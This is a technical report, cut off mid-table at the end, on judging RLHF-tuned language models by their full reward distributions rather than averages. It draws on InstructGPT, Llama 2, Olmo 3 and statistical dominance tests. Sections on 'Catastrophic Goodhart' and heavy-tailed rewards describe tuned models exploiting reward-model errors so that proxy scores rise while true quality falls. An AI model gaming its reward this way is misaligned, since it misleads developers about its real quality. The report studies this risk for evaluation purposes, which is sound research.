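The 2020 summarisation study is the easiest early result to trust, because the OpenAI labellers whose choices had trained the reward model also judged the finished summaries. On a seven-point scale, 45% of the larger reinforcement-tuned model's summaries received the top overall score, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human-written summaries. Correcting for length lowered the tuned model's preference rate by about 5 points, but people still preferred its summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time. The improvement carried over to news articles, where the model tuned on Reddit posts did almost as well as a supervised model trained on news summaries.

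InstructGPT was trained on the preferences of the same labellers who evaluated it, so in 2022 Ouyang and colleagues added a second group who had produced none of the training data. Both groups gave much the same ranking, from worst to best: plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt, the supervised model, and the reinforcement-tuned models. People preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Reward models trained on data from four-fifths of the labellers predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, not far below their 72.4% accuracy for the labellers in the training data.

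OpenAI trained the supervised model for 16 passes over the data. The model's fit to unseen demonstrations got worse after the first pass, but OpenAI continued because human ratings and the scores from its reward model kept improving. OpenAI also used the reward score to pick the final version, so the reward model is not a neutral judge of the supervised model either.

*Llama 2* contains the best-known plot of full reward distributions. Scores rose from the supervised model through successive reinforcement-tuned versions, and the worst answers gradually disappeared. Meta attributes this to the varying quality of human demonstrations, since a supervised model learns to imitate the poor ones too. People find it easier to reject a poor answer than to avoid ever writing one. Their rejections train the reward model, which then gives poor answers low scores during reinforcement learning, so the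 language model learns to avoid them.

Meta supplied the judge for this plot and had used its scores to guide the training. To check the judge, Meta had annotators rate a separate set of answers on a seven-point scale, and their ratings broadly tracked the reward scores. A more general reward model, trained on open datasets, showed no sign of diverging from Meta's reward models. Meta also had GPT-4 compare the Llama models with ChatGPT. GPT-4 favoured the Llama models less strongly than Meta's judge did, but still gave the latest version a win rate above 60%.

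Human raters were less impressed with the largest Llama 2 chat model. They preferred it to ChatGPT in 36% of comparisons, called 31.5% ties and preferred ChatGPT in the rest, which is close to a draw. The prompts differed from those used with GPT-4, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Meta also had people evaluate major versions, but this comparison was between finished models and their competitors, not between successive training stages. The human evidence for each step in the plot is therefore weaker than for InstructGPT.

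By 2024, researchers outside the large companies were running similar experiments. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* describes work on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, scored by its average over a suite of benchmarks. DPO on an older, noisier preference dataset gained 1.3 points. Better data added 2.9 points, and switching from DPO to PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, added another 1.2, so data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The newsletter calls the PPO models "extremely yappy", though they also did well on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses a prompted judge and corrects for length.

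### Scoring open checkpoints

Pant's 2025 experiment is a small example of the method this report describes. Pant trained three variants of OPT-350M, an old 350-million-parameter model from Meta, and used an open reward model to score their answers and the base model's. Fifty of the prompts were ordinary, and another 50 contained words such as "kill". Pant counted an answer as helpful if it scored above −2 and as harmless if it scored at least −3.

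| Variant | Mean score, ordinary prompts | Helpful | Mean score, harmful prompts | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −2.89 | 22% | −3.60 | 42% |
| Supervised | −1.32 | 56% | −3.52 | 48% |
| DPO only | −2.35 | 46% | −3.58 | 36% |
| Supervised, then DPO | −1.15 | 66% | −3.68 | 44% |

The means and the percentages rank the models in the same order on the ordinary prompts, and the gaps are large. The rankings differ on the harmful prompts, where the model with both kinds of training has the lowest mean but the second-highest share of harmless answers. Pant writes that the base model did worst on both kinds of prompt, but the harmful-prompt figures don't support this. The differences on harmful prompts are probably noise, since 42% and 48% of 50 prompts are only three answers apart. Percentages based on fixed cut-offs also depend on each prompt's offset. Nobody checked the ranking by hand,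 and the judge was trained partly on the same preference dataset as the variants.

Karouzos and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with 13 checkpoints (saved versions) of Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and 15 tasks. Olmo 3 branches into three lines:

- Think models learn to write out their reasoning before answering. They go through supervised training on about 2.3 million examples from two other reasoning models, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.
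- Instruct models answer directly. They go through the same three stages with more varied data.
- RL-Zero models skip the first two stages and apply reinforcement learning straight to the base model.

The Instruct line's supervised stage starts from the supervised Think model, not from the base model. An evaluator who treats the base, supervised, DPO and final Instruct models as four successive steps would therefore miss the supervised Think stage.

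GPT-4.1-mini, prompted with instructions, judged the tasks without a checkable answer. It preferred the base model's news summaries to human-written references between 26% and 48% of the time, and those of the final Think and Instruct models between 83% and 95% of the time. On WildBench, a set of difficult user requests, the score rose from −2.0 for the base model to 4.6 for Think and 6.1 for Instruct. Some of Instruct's training data came from GPT-4.1, a close relative of the judge, which may have raised Instruct's scores. But Think also improved greatly, and its supervised data came from models outside OpenAI, so bias toward related models is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

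Prompt format could change these scores substantially even after tuning. Making the Think model skip its reasoning lowered its WildBench score from 4.6 to 1.4 with no change to the weights.

### Better answers, and fewer kinds of them

The answers became more alike as the scores rose. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt and used another network to measure how much they differed in meaning. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored, averaged over the 15 tasks.

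| Line | Supervised stage | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Earlier studies disagreed about which training stage reduces diversity, perhaps because the answer varies by model, as it does in the table. Think lost most of its diversity while imitating just two teacher models, which left little for DPO to remove. Instruct started with broader data and lost more diversity later, and the two models ended up almost equally diverse.

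Khoriaty and colleagues found the same downward trend in the older OLMo 2 7B with a different measure. They measured how unlikely an answer is under a separate base model, given nine other answers to the same prompt, and lowered the score for incoherent text. On general instructions, the average fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after supervised training, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. About three-quarters of the drop came after supervised training, but some of that may be due to the prompt format, because the base model received bare prompts and the others used their chat template.

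A model's answers can become less diverse because it makes fewer mistakes, which isn't a bad thing. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from a real narrowing of the correct answers by also measuring diversity among correct answers only. Narrowing accounted for less than 10% of the lost diversity on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with 57% to 64% for mathematics and 83% for following precise instructions.

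The trade-off is starker in creative writing, which has no correct answers to filter by. GPT-4.1-mini preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. But 16 samples from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories, while 16 from the finished models contained only about 2.6. The Think model's vocabulary became more varied even as its plots converged. Judging one story at a time cannot detect this loss of variety between stories, so a reward comparison shows only the improvement.

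How much reinforcement tuning narrows a model's outputs also depends on the prompt. *Llama 2* describes an early test with 10 creative and 10 factual prompts, in which reinforcement tuning preserved much of the variety in poems and similar tasks but made answers to factual questions nearly uniform, even at high temperatures.

### Whether tuning adds ability

A higher reward score means that a model's answers have moved towards what the judge prefers. They can do so even if the model has learned nothing new. The formula for a DPO model's implicit score, solved for the tuned model's probability, gives

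π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This is also the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its score. Suppose the starting model gives an excellent answer 2% of the time and a mediocre answer otherwise, the judge scores the excellent answer 4 points higher, and β is 1. The excellent answer's probability relative to the mediocre answer's grows by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which raises its probability to 53%. The average score rises by about 2 points, although the starting model could already produce both answers.

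In practice, training generalises from one prompt to another, and it can make an answer common even if the starting model would give it only once in a billion tries. For practical purposes, that is a new ability. It is therefore useful to ask how many samples the starting model needs to produce a good answer. If a good answer has probability p, the chance of seeing at least one in k independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 5%, that is 56% for 16 samples and over 99% for 100.

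Meta's developers drew up to 100 answers per prompt from their chat models and plotted the median and maximum reward. The median stayed flat as the number of samples grew, while the maximum kept rising. For most of the project, they trained each new version by fine-tuning on the highest-scoring answers. The models in the plot had already had some tuning. Meta's own reward model scored the answers, and it may have overrated some of those it ranked highest.

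Tests with checkable answers avoid that problem. On GSM8K, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model answered 56% of questions correctly at the first attempt, while Instruct answered 80% and Think 93%. Given 16 attempts per question, each model answered 94% to 97% of the questions correctly at least once. Nearly all of the tuned models' advantage on this test was therefore in how reliably they answered correctly. GSM8K is easy by current standards, however, and the result may not hold for problems that a base model almost never solves.

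The number of attempts can reverse a ranking. On HumanEval, Think scored 87.7% and Instruct 81.2% with one attempt, but with 16 attempts Think scored 95.7% and Instruct 98.2%. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues in which base models overtook their reinforcement-tuned versions once both had enough attempts. This suggests that tuning had made some already rare correct answers even less likely.

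*Thomson* (2026), which describes the continued training of frontier models, reports contrary evidence. It uses reward@k, the best reward among k samples, with graded rewards from task environments and prompts held out of the training. After two stages of DPO, the model beat the checkpoint it had started from at every k tested, on every group of tasks. This shows that tuning can improve a model's average answers without making its best ones worse. It doesn't rule out that DPO only made existing good answers more frequent. In that case, the lead should shrink towards zero as k grows, but the gap might close only at a larger k than those tested.

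Some improvements need no new knowledge, such as sticking to a supplied text. On tasks where the answer should rely only on such a text, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Other abilities may decline while preference scores rise. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, and they recovered much of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. Meta's third reinforcement-tuned version of Llama 2 was worse than its predecessors at writing rhymes, though it was better overall. It had been trained on only the best samples from the previous version, and the developers fixed the problem by adding back top samples from earlier rounds.

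## What a distribution shows that an average hides

Suppose every answer from model A scores 1, while 90% of model B's answers score 2 and the other 10% score −8. Both models average 1. This example assumes for now that scores are comparable across prompts, so the prompt offset doesn't matter.

### Two models with the same average

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 1 | 2 |
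| Variance | 0 | 9 |
| 5% quantile | 1 | −8 |
| Mean of the worst half | 1 | 0 |
| Head-to-head wins | 10% | 90% |

B's variance is 0.9 × (2 − 1)² + 0.1 × (−8 − 1)² = 9. The median and the win rate favour B, and the figures for the low end favour A. Which of them matters depends on how people will use the model. Someone who wants ideas for a poem can throw the bad ones away, but a company that sends replies without checking them will send the bad ones to customers.

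The win rate doesn't measure how badly B loses when it loses, and this can distort rankings in practice. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) combined eight automatic metrics into one score and applied it to 5,000 samples from a dataset of instructions. Ranking the models by average win rate put Flan-T5, an older Google model, sixth. Every other ranking in the comparison, including those based on ChatGPT's scores, put it close to last. The paper measures the low end with the tail value at risk, the average score of the worst 5%, 10% or any other share of the answers. The table's "mean of the worst half" is the 50% version.

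Reporting the standard deviation next to the mean is common, but the standard deviation doesn't show whether the scores far from the mean are high or low. A model C that scores 0 nine times in ten and 10 once in ten has a mean of 1 and a variance of 9, the same as B, although C is usually mediocre and occasionally excellent. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean to penalize risk can even give a lower result to a model that never scores below the one it is compared with. A model that scores 1 nine times in ten and 11 once in ten has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, which gives it −1, while A gets 1.

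### Random failures and fixed failures

The table doesn't show whether B's failures depend on the prompt. If every answer has a one-in-ten chance of failing, whatever the prompt, all four answers fail on only about one prompt in 10,000, so best-of-4 raises the average to 1.999. If B instead always fails on the same tenth of the prompts, all four answers to those prompts score −8 and the average stays at 1.

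The law of total variance separates the two cases:

Var(r) = average over prompts of Var(r | x) + variance across prompts of E(r | x)

Here r is the score and x is the prompt. The within-prompt term measures how much the scores of answers to the same prompt differ. The between-prompt term measures how much the average score differs from prompt to prompt.

| How B fails | Within-prompt variance | Between-prompt variance | Best-of-4 average |
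|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the answers to every prompt | 9 | 0 | 1.999 |
| Half of the answers to a fifth of the prompts | 5 | 4 | 1.875 |
| All answers to a tenth of the prompts | 0 | 9 | 1 |

With one answer per prompt, the three versions of B produce the same histogram, so no statistic computed from the scores can distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires at least two answers per prompt. Half the squared difference between the two scores, averaged over many prompts, estimates the within-prompt variance. Out of 100 prompts, about 18 would get one good answer and one bad one if failures were random, and none would if failures were fixed.

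Finding out which prompts cause failures takes more samples. A prompt on which the model fails a tenth of the time will yield four good answers in a row 66% of the time, and an evaluator needs 29 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. With few samples, the between-prompt variance also looks too large, because each prompt's average is noisy. If B fails at random, averages of four answers have a variance of 9/4 even though the prompts don't differ. To correct for this, the evaluator has to subtract the within-prompt variance divided by the number of samples per prompt.

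The split also determines whether sampling more answers per prompt makes the overall mean more precise. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives the formula for right-or-wrong scores, and its general form also applies to rewards. With M prompts and N answers to each, the variance of the mean is the within-prompt variance divided by MN plus the between-prompt variance divided by M. On 100 prompts with one answer each, the standard error of B's mean is 0.3. Sampling four answers per prompt halves it if the failures are random, but leaves it at 0.3 if they are fixed, in which case only adding prompts reduces it.

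Real models fall in between. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both parts of the variance in the difference between two models' scores, across many model pairs. At temperatures of 0.7 to 1, the within-prompt part was usually larger. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the within-prompt part dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and the between-prompt part at 0.2, while the total hardly changed. These were all right-or-wrong scores, so reward scores may split differently. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) collected 12,000 lists of uses for plastic bottles and found that variation within a model accounted for 11% to 34% of the total variance. With that much variation, taking a single sample per prompt could reverse the ranking of the more erratic models, such as Grok 4.1.

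Unless scores are comparable across prompts, the between-prompt variance of one model's scores includes the spread of the per-prompt offsets, though the within-prompt variance does not. The offsets cancel in the difference between two variants' scores on the same prompt, so applying the law of total variance to that difference keeps them out of both parts. If B always fails on the same tenth of the prompts, it trails A by 9 points on those and leads by 1 on the rest, whatever the offsets are.

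### What common shapes indicate

A histogram with two peaks usually means that the model gives two kinds of answer. Refusals are one common cause, because they resemble each other and so get similar scores, low from a helpfulness judge and possibly high from a safety judge. Answers cut off by a short token limit are another. Reading ten answers from each peak normally reveals the cause. If the answers to a single prompt fall in both peaks, the model's behaviour varies from sample to sample. If each prompt's answers fall in one peak, the prompts differ, and the second peak may come only from score offsets between them.

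On problems with a checkable answer, the two groups can be right and wrong solutions. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Right answers had the higher average score, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Their method fits two overlapping bell curves to one problem's scores and treats the curve with the higher average as the right answers, without knowing which answers are right. This guess can be wrong, especially when the scores don't form two clear groups.

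Reinforcement learning often narrows the peak of the score distribution. The model may have stopped giving bad answers, which removes the low scores and leaves the high ones. It may also have settled on one way of answering, which makes both very low and very high scores rarer. Or the judge may give nearly the same score to any reply that looks polished. Telling these explanations apart requires a measure of diversity that doesn't depend on the judge, like the one Karouzos and colleagues used.

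A narrower peak also reduces the gain from best-of-n. If the scores for one prompt follow a bell curve, the best of four answers scores on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. A supervised model with a mean of 0 and a within-prompt standard deviation of 1.5 therefore reaches about 1.5 with best-of-4. A reinforcement-tuned model with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 reaches the same level, so its one-point lead disappears. The gain also depends on the distribution's shape. B has a standard deviation of 3 but gains only 1 point from best-of-4, because all of its unusual answers are bad. C has the same standard deviation and rises from 1 to 3.4.

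A score distribution has a long low tail when occasional answers score far below the rest. Meta's plot of successive Llama 2 versions showed such a tail shrinking with training. It helps to read the answers in a tail before interpreting it, because they can include harmful or false answers, but also empty replies, answers in an unexpected language, and good answers in a style missing from the judge's training data. The tail may also contain very few answers.

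### Spread as a training signal

The within-prompt variance affects training as well as evaluation. In reinforcement learning, the model samples several answers to a prompt, and training makes each one more or less likely depending on how far its score is from the average for that prompt. If all the answers score the same, nothing changes. The total variance of B's scores is 9 whether its failures are random or fixed, but B would soon learn to avoid random failures. With fixed failures, it would get no signal from the failing prompts, because every answer to them scores −8.

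*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when reward variance is low. Reward variance is the variance of a reward model's scores over the answers that a given language model gives to a prompt. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own score, and it holds however accurately the reward model ranks answers. A reward model can rank answers accurately and still have low variance, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, not on the gaps between them.

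To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a supervised model with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, to represent the true preferences. Five of the reward models differed in how much of their training data came from the language model's own answers. A sixth ranked every pair as ArmoRM did but gave scores that were closer together. The researchers put all the scores on a common scale before training, because multiplying rewards by ten multiplies their variance by a hundred.

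| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on its own answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward model was perfectly accurate, but training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one of the imperfect reward models even worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with a simple average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, partly because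 the squeezed model was in the set. These figures come from only a handful of reward models. Accuracy mattered more as training went on, because with an imperfect reward model the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall.

In another experiment with public reward models, the best one depended on which language model was being trained. One inaccurate reward model gave the highest variance for every language model. Training with it produced the largest gain in its own score, but not a matching gain in the true reward. High variance speeds up training but doesn't ensure that training improves the true reward.

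A narrow spread can mean either that the variant answers consistently or that the judge barely distinguishes between its answers. How a judge computes its score can be enough to narrow the spread. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model graded answers on several criteria. The variance in scores among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts, was 0.20 for following instructions and 0.18 for completeness, but only 0.10 for the single score that combined the criteria.

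Later studies have tried to use the theorem and also found its limits. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) aims to speed up training by raising the variance. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) examined which scoring errors do damage. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the model gives the mediocre answer far more often than the best one. Training on these true values first pushes the model towards the mediocre answer, where it can get stuck for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, training moves the model straight to the best one.

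Shang and colleagues therefore built a version of accuracy that doesn't count ranking errors among answers scoring below the model's current average, since training moves the model away from those anyway. In tests with 13 reward models and four language models, this measure usually predicted the gain from training better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so a reward model's scores don't yet reliably predict how well it will train a given model.

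### When the highest scores are errors

The rare scores of 10 count in C's favor only if the judge is right about them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true quality plus an error and studies how well the KL penalty, which is meant to keep a tuned model close to its starting point, works when errors are extreme. That depends on whether the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

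Suppose the starting model's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. A score above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion answers. A tuned model that gives such an answer once in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 1 point on average. Its KL divergence from the starting model is roughly

(1/1,000) × ln [(1/1,000) / (1/1,000,000,000)] ≈ 0.014

If the tuned model instead scores above a million once in a million answers, the gain is again at least 1 point, and the divergence falls to about 0.00003. With a light tail, such as a chance of e^−t, the same two changes each produce a divergence of about 1. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that with heavy tails, some models have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the extreme scores come from errors, true quality may not improve at all. If the errors are light-tailed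 and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

They then looked for heavy tails in practice by using Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 short texts from a Llama 7B chat model. The histogram was close to a bell curve with a longer tail on the low side, so it gave no sign of a heavy upper tail. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. A deliberate search for high-scoring strings found little worth exploiting. Using the highest-scoring string in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13.

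This is moderately reassuring, but the search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. Kwa and colleagues also think that errors and quality are probably not independent, because whatever triggers a large error may also make the answer bad. Light tails alone therefore can't rule out overoptimisation.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they created heavy tails artificially. They raised the size of each training reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. This preserves the order of the scores, so it does not affect the reward model's accuracy or any win rate based on it. But when they trained on the altered rewards with the usual KL penalty,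 the score from a stronger reward model not used in training rose and then collapsed, while the training reward generally kept climbing. A Rényi penalty, which punishes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily, prevented the collapse.

Trouble at the top doesn't require heavy tails in the technical sense. In the data of Yano and colleagues, wrong answers often had the more variable scores, and with enough samples the highest-scoring wrong answer can overtake the highest-scoring right one. For bell-shaped scores, this happens at roughly

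n* = exp[(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²)]

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation for right answers, and μ₂ and σ₂ are those for wrong ones. With means 1 point apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.25, the turning point is about 3,000 samples. If the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.4, it is about 23. Best-of-n helps up to around this point and does harm beyond it. Yano and colleagues add that a heavy upper tail is harmless when the right answers supply it, so the overall histogram can't show whether high scores are trustworthy. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) likewise argues that the reward model's accuracy among the best answers governs the result of training. An evaluator who sees a few exceptional scores should have someone check those answers before crediting the variant with them.

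### What averages do well

One advantage of the average is that it matches the training objective. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, usually minus a KL penalty, so the average is the direct test of whether training worked. Leaving the penalty aside, that objective doesn't distinguish between A and B. If a developer cares about the difference, the reward has to reflect it.

Averages are also much easier to estimate than tails. Suppose B failed only once in a hundred answers, which would make its true mean 1.9. A sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing no failures. In that case, the evaluator would estimate the mean at 2, which is nearly right, but would also estimate the average of the worst hundredth at 2, when it is really −8. Comparing variants prompt by prompt and averaging over several answers improves the precision further. On HumanEval's 164 programming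 problems, Wang estimates that the two steps together reduce the smallest detectable difference between typical models from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

Prompt offsets don't affect the difference between means or the win rate, so neither requires the assumption behind the table for A and B. An evaluator who has only one answer per prompt from an ordinary reward model should therefore rely mainly on these two measures.

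The mean is sensitive to the exact size of extreme scores. B ties with A only because its failures score −8. If they scored −4, B would average 1.4 and have the higher mean, but the median and the win rate would not change. Preference training constrains large score gaps only weakly, so it hardly settles whether −8 or −4 is right. When the mean and the win rate disagree, as they do for A and B, the useful next step is to read some of the lowest-scoring answers and decide how bad they are.

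## Statistics for comparing two reward distributions

Several statistics compare whole distributions rather than a single summary of each. Models A and B are again the example. They have equal means, but A always scores 1, while B scores 2 nine times in ten and −8 otherwise. Most of these statistics start from the cumulative curve F(z), the share of a model's answers that score z or less. A lower curve is better because fewer answers score at or below any given z.

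### First- and second-order dominance

Model X dominates model Y in the first order if F_X(z) ≤ F_Y(z) at every score z. Every quantile of X is then at least as high as the same quantile of Y. *Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026) restates the classical result that X dominates Y exactly when everyone who prefers higher scores would choose X, however they value the differences between scores. First-order dominance therefore depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching the scale doesn't affect it.

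A's cumulative distribution curve jumps from 0 to 1 at a score of 1. B's curve rises from 0 to 0.1 at −8 and to 1 at 2. A's curve is lower at a score of 0 (0 against 0.1), but B's is lower at 1.5 (0.1 against 1). Because the curves cross, neither model has first-order stochastic dominance over the other.

Second-order dominance compares the areas under the curves:

G(η) = ∫ F(z) dz, from −∞ to η

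The area under a model's cumulative reward distribution up to η equals the average amount by which its answers' rewards fall short of η, where answers scoring above η have a shortfall of zero. X dominates Y in the second order if X's area is no larger than Y's at every η.

| η | A's area | B's area |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 2 and above | η − 1 | η − 1 |

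A's area never exceeds B's, so A dominates in the second order. Anyone who prefers higher scores and dislikes risk should choose A. Nitsure and colleagues use an equivalent test that compares the average scores of each model's worst 5%, 10% or any other share of answers. A dominates if its average is at least as high as B's for every share. At 100%, this average is the mean, so a model with a lower mean can never dominate. If B's failures scored −4, its mean would be 1.4, but A's worst half would still average higher than B's, so neither model would dominate.

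Second-order dominance, unlike first-order dominance, depends on the distances between scores. For a reward model, these distances are log-odds of preference, and training constrains large ones poorly.

Arnold and colleagues note that when scores are normally distributed, first-order dominance requires equal standard deviations. Second-order dominance requires only that one model's mean be at least as high as the other's and its standard deviation no larger. Reinforcement tuning often raises the mean and narrows the spread. When it does both, and if scores are normally distributed, the tuned model would have second-order dominance over the original but not first-order dominance.

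Both tests assume that scores are comparable across prompts. If one model scores 2 and 0 on two prompts and another scores 1 on both, the steadier model dominates in the second order, but adding 5 to every score on the second prompt makes the other model dominate. Second-order dominance on pooled raw scores can therefore depend on arbitrary prompt offsets.

### Reference quantiles

One way to remove the offsets is to choose a reference model, sample its answers to each prompt, and replace every score with the share of those answers that it beats:

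q(x, y) = P[r(x, y′) < r(x, y)] + ½ P[r(x, y′) = r(x, y)]

The reference quantile of an answer to prompt x is the probability that it scores higher than y′, a random answer from the reference model to the same prompt, with ties counting half. If the reference model's answers score −1, 0, 1 and 3, an answer that scores 2 has a reference quantile of 0.75. Adding 50 to all five scores or doubling them doesn't change this quantile.

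For one answer, q is the chance of beating a random answer from the reference model. Averaging q over a variant's answers and over the prompts gives the win rate, which is the chance that a random answer from the variant beats a random answer from the reference model. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) states this link for a fixed reward model. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) adds that the win rate depends on the reward only through q.

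The distribution of q contains information that its average doesn't. If exact ties are negligible, the reference model's own quantiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1 on every prompt, as Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) explain in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, where they use the quantile as a training reward. We can therefore compare a variant's histogram with a flat line. If 15% of a variant's answers have quantiles below 0.05, it gives very poor answers three times as often as the reference model, though its win rate may still be high. Dominance tests also work on these quantiles, and the offsets can't affect the result.

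A win rate calculated from summary statistics can be badly wrong. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) estimates it as Φ(Δ / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)), where Δ is the difference in means, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For A and B, this formula gives 50%, but B wins 90% of the time. If one model beats another by exactly 1 point on each of a hundred prompts and the offsets range evenly from 0 to 20, the formula gives about 55% with pooled standard deviations, but the true win rate is 100%.

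Reference quantiles have their own costs:

- They discard the size of a failure. With A as the reference model, B's answers have quantiles of 1 or 0, and a failure gets 0 whether it scored −8 or 0.5. A's second-order dominance disappears, because it rested on how bad the failures were.
- They saturate when the reference model is weak. GPT-4.1-mini preferred the finished Olmo 3 models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so the base model would be a poor reference for telling those two apart. The supervised model is usually a better choice.
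- They need several reference answers per prompt. *InfAlign* (2024) estimates the quantile from K sampled answers. With 10 of them, an answer whose true quantile is 0.9 gets an estimate with a standard error of 0.09. These errors average out in the win rate, but they blur the histogram.

### Almost-dominance

First-order dominance fails if the curves cross anywhere, even by a little. *deep-significance* (2022), a software package for comparing neural networks, calls the strict definition "too strict to be practical". It uses a relaxed version that permits some violation. Nitsure and colleagues measure the violation with the quantile functions Q:

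ε = ∫ [Q_Y(p) − Q_X(p)]₊² dp / ∫ [Q_X(p) − Q_Y(p)]² dp

Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and the plus sign means the numerator includes only the places where Y is ahead. The ratio is 0 if X dominates Y and 1 if Y dominates X. X almost dominates Y if the ratio is below a chosen threshold.

Suppose a supervised model and a reinforcement-tuned model both have normally distributed scores, with means of 0 and 1 and standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.5, respectively. Their cumulative distributions cross at a score of 1.5, which each model exceeds in 16% of its answers. The supervised model is more likely to exceed any score above that point. The violation ratio is just under 0.04, so the tuned model almost dominates by any usual threshold. Whether the violation is negligible depends on the use, since the two models reach about the same average score with best-of-4 sampling.

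A is 9 points ahead of B on the worst tenth, which contributes 0.1 × 81 = 8.1 to the total squared difference, and 1 point behind on the rest, which contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The ratio for A over B is the share of that total from where A is behind, or 0.9 / (8.1 + 0.9) = 0.1. A therefore almost dominates B at a threshold of 0.25 but not at 0.08.

Squaring the gaps strongly affects the ratio here. Leshno and Levy's original 2002 definition uses unsquared gaps, which total 0.9 in each direction for A and B and give a ratio of exactly 0.5. Without squaring, the difference between the two areas equals the difference in means, so the ratio falls below 0.5 only for the model with the higher mean. Squaring gives large gaps extra weight. Here that favours A by putting more weight on scores of −8, whose exact size is doubtful. Second-order almost-dominance uses the same ratio with integrated quantiles.

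### The benchmark of Nitsure and colleagues

Nitsure and colleagues applied these ideas to 12 instruction-following language models. They scored each answer with eight automatic metrics that compare it with an expected answer. To combine the metrics, they replaced each score with its rank among all the models' answers to all the prompts, then took the geometric mean of the eight ranks.

A threshold that suits one pair of models may not produce a consistent ranking of twelve, so they also built a relative test that needs none:

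1. Compute the violation ratio for every ordered pair of models.
2. Average each model's ratios against all the others. A low average means that the model comes close to dominating the field.
3. Subtract one model's average from another's to get the test statistic for that pair.
4. Resample the scores 1,000 times to estimate how much the statistic varies by chance (a bootstrap).
5. Test every pair at a significance level reduced to allow for the number of tests, and rank the models by how many tests they win.

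The table shows the models' rankings by mean win rate, by relative first- and second-order dominance, and by second-order dominance on scores derived from ChatGPT's comparisons of the answers.

| Model | Mean win rate | First-order | Second-order | Second-order, ChatGPT's scores |
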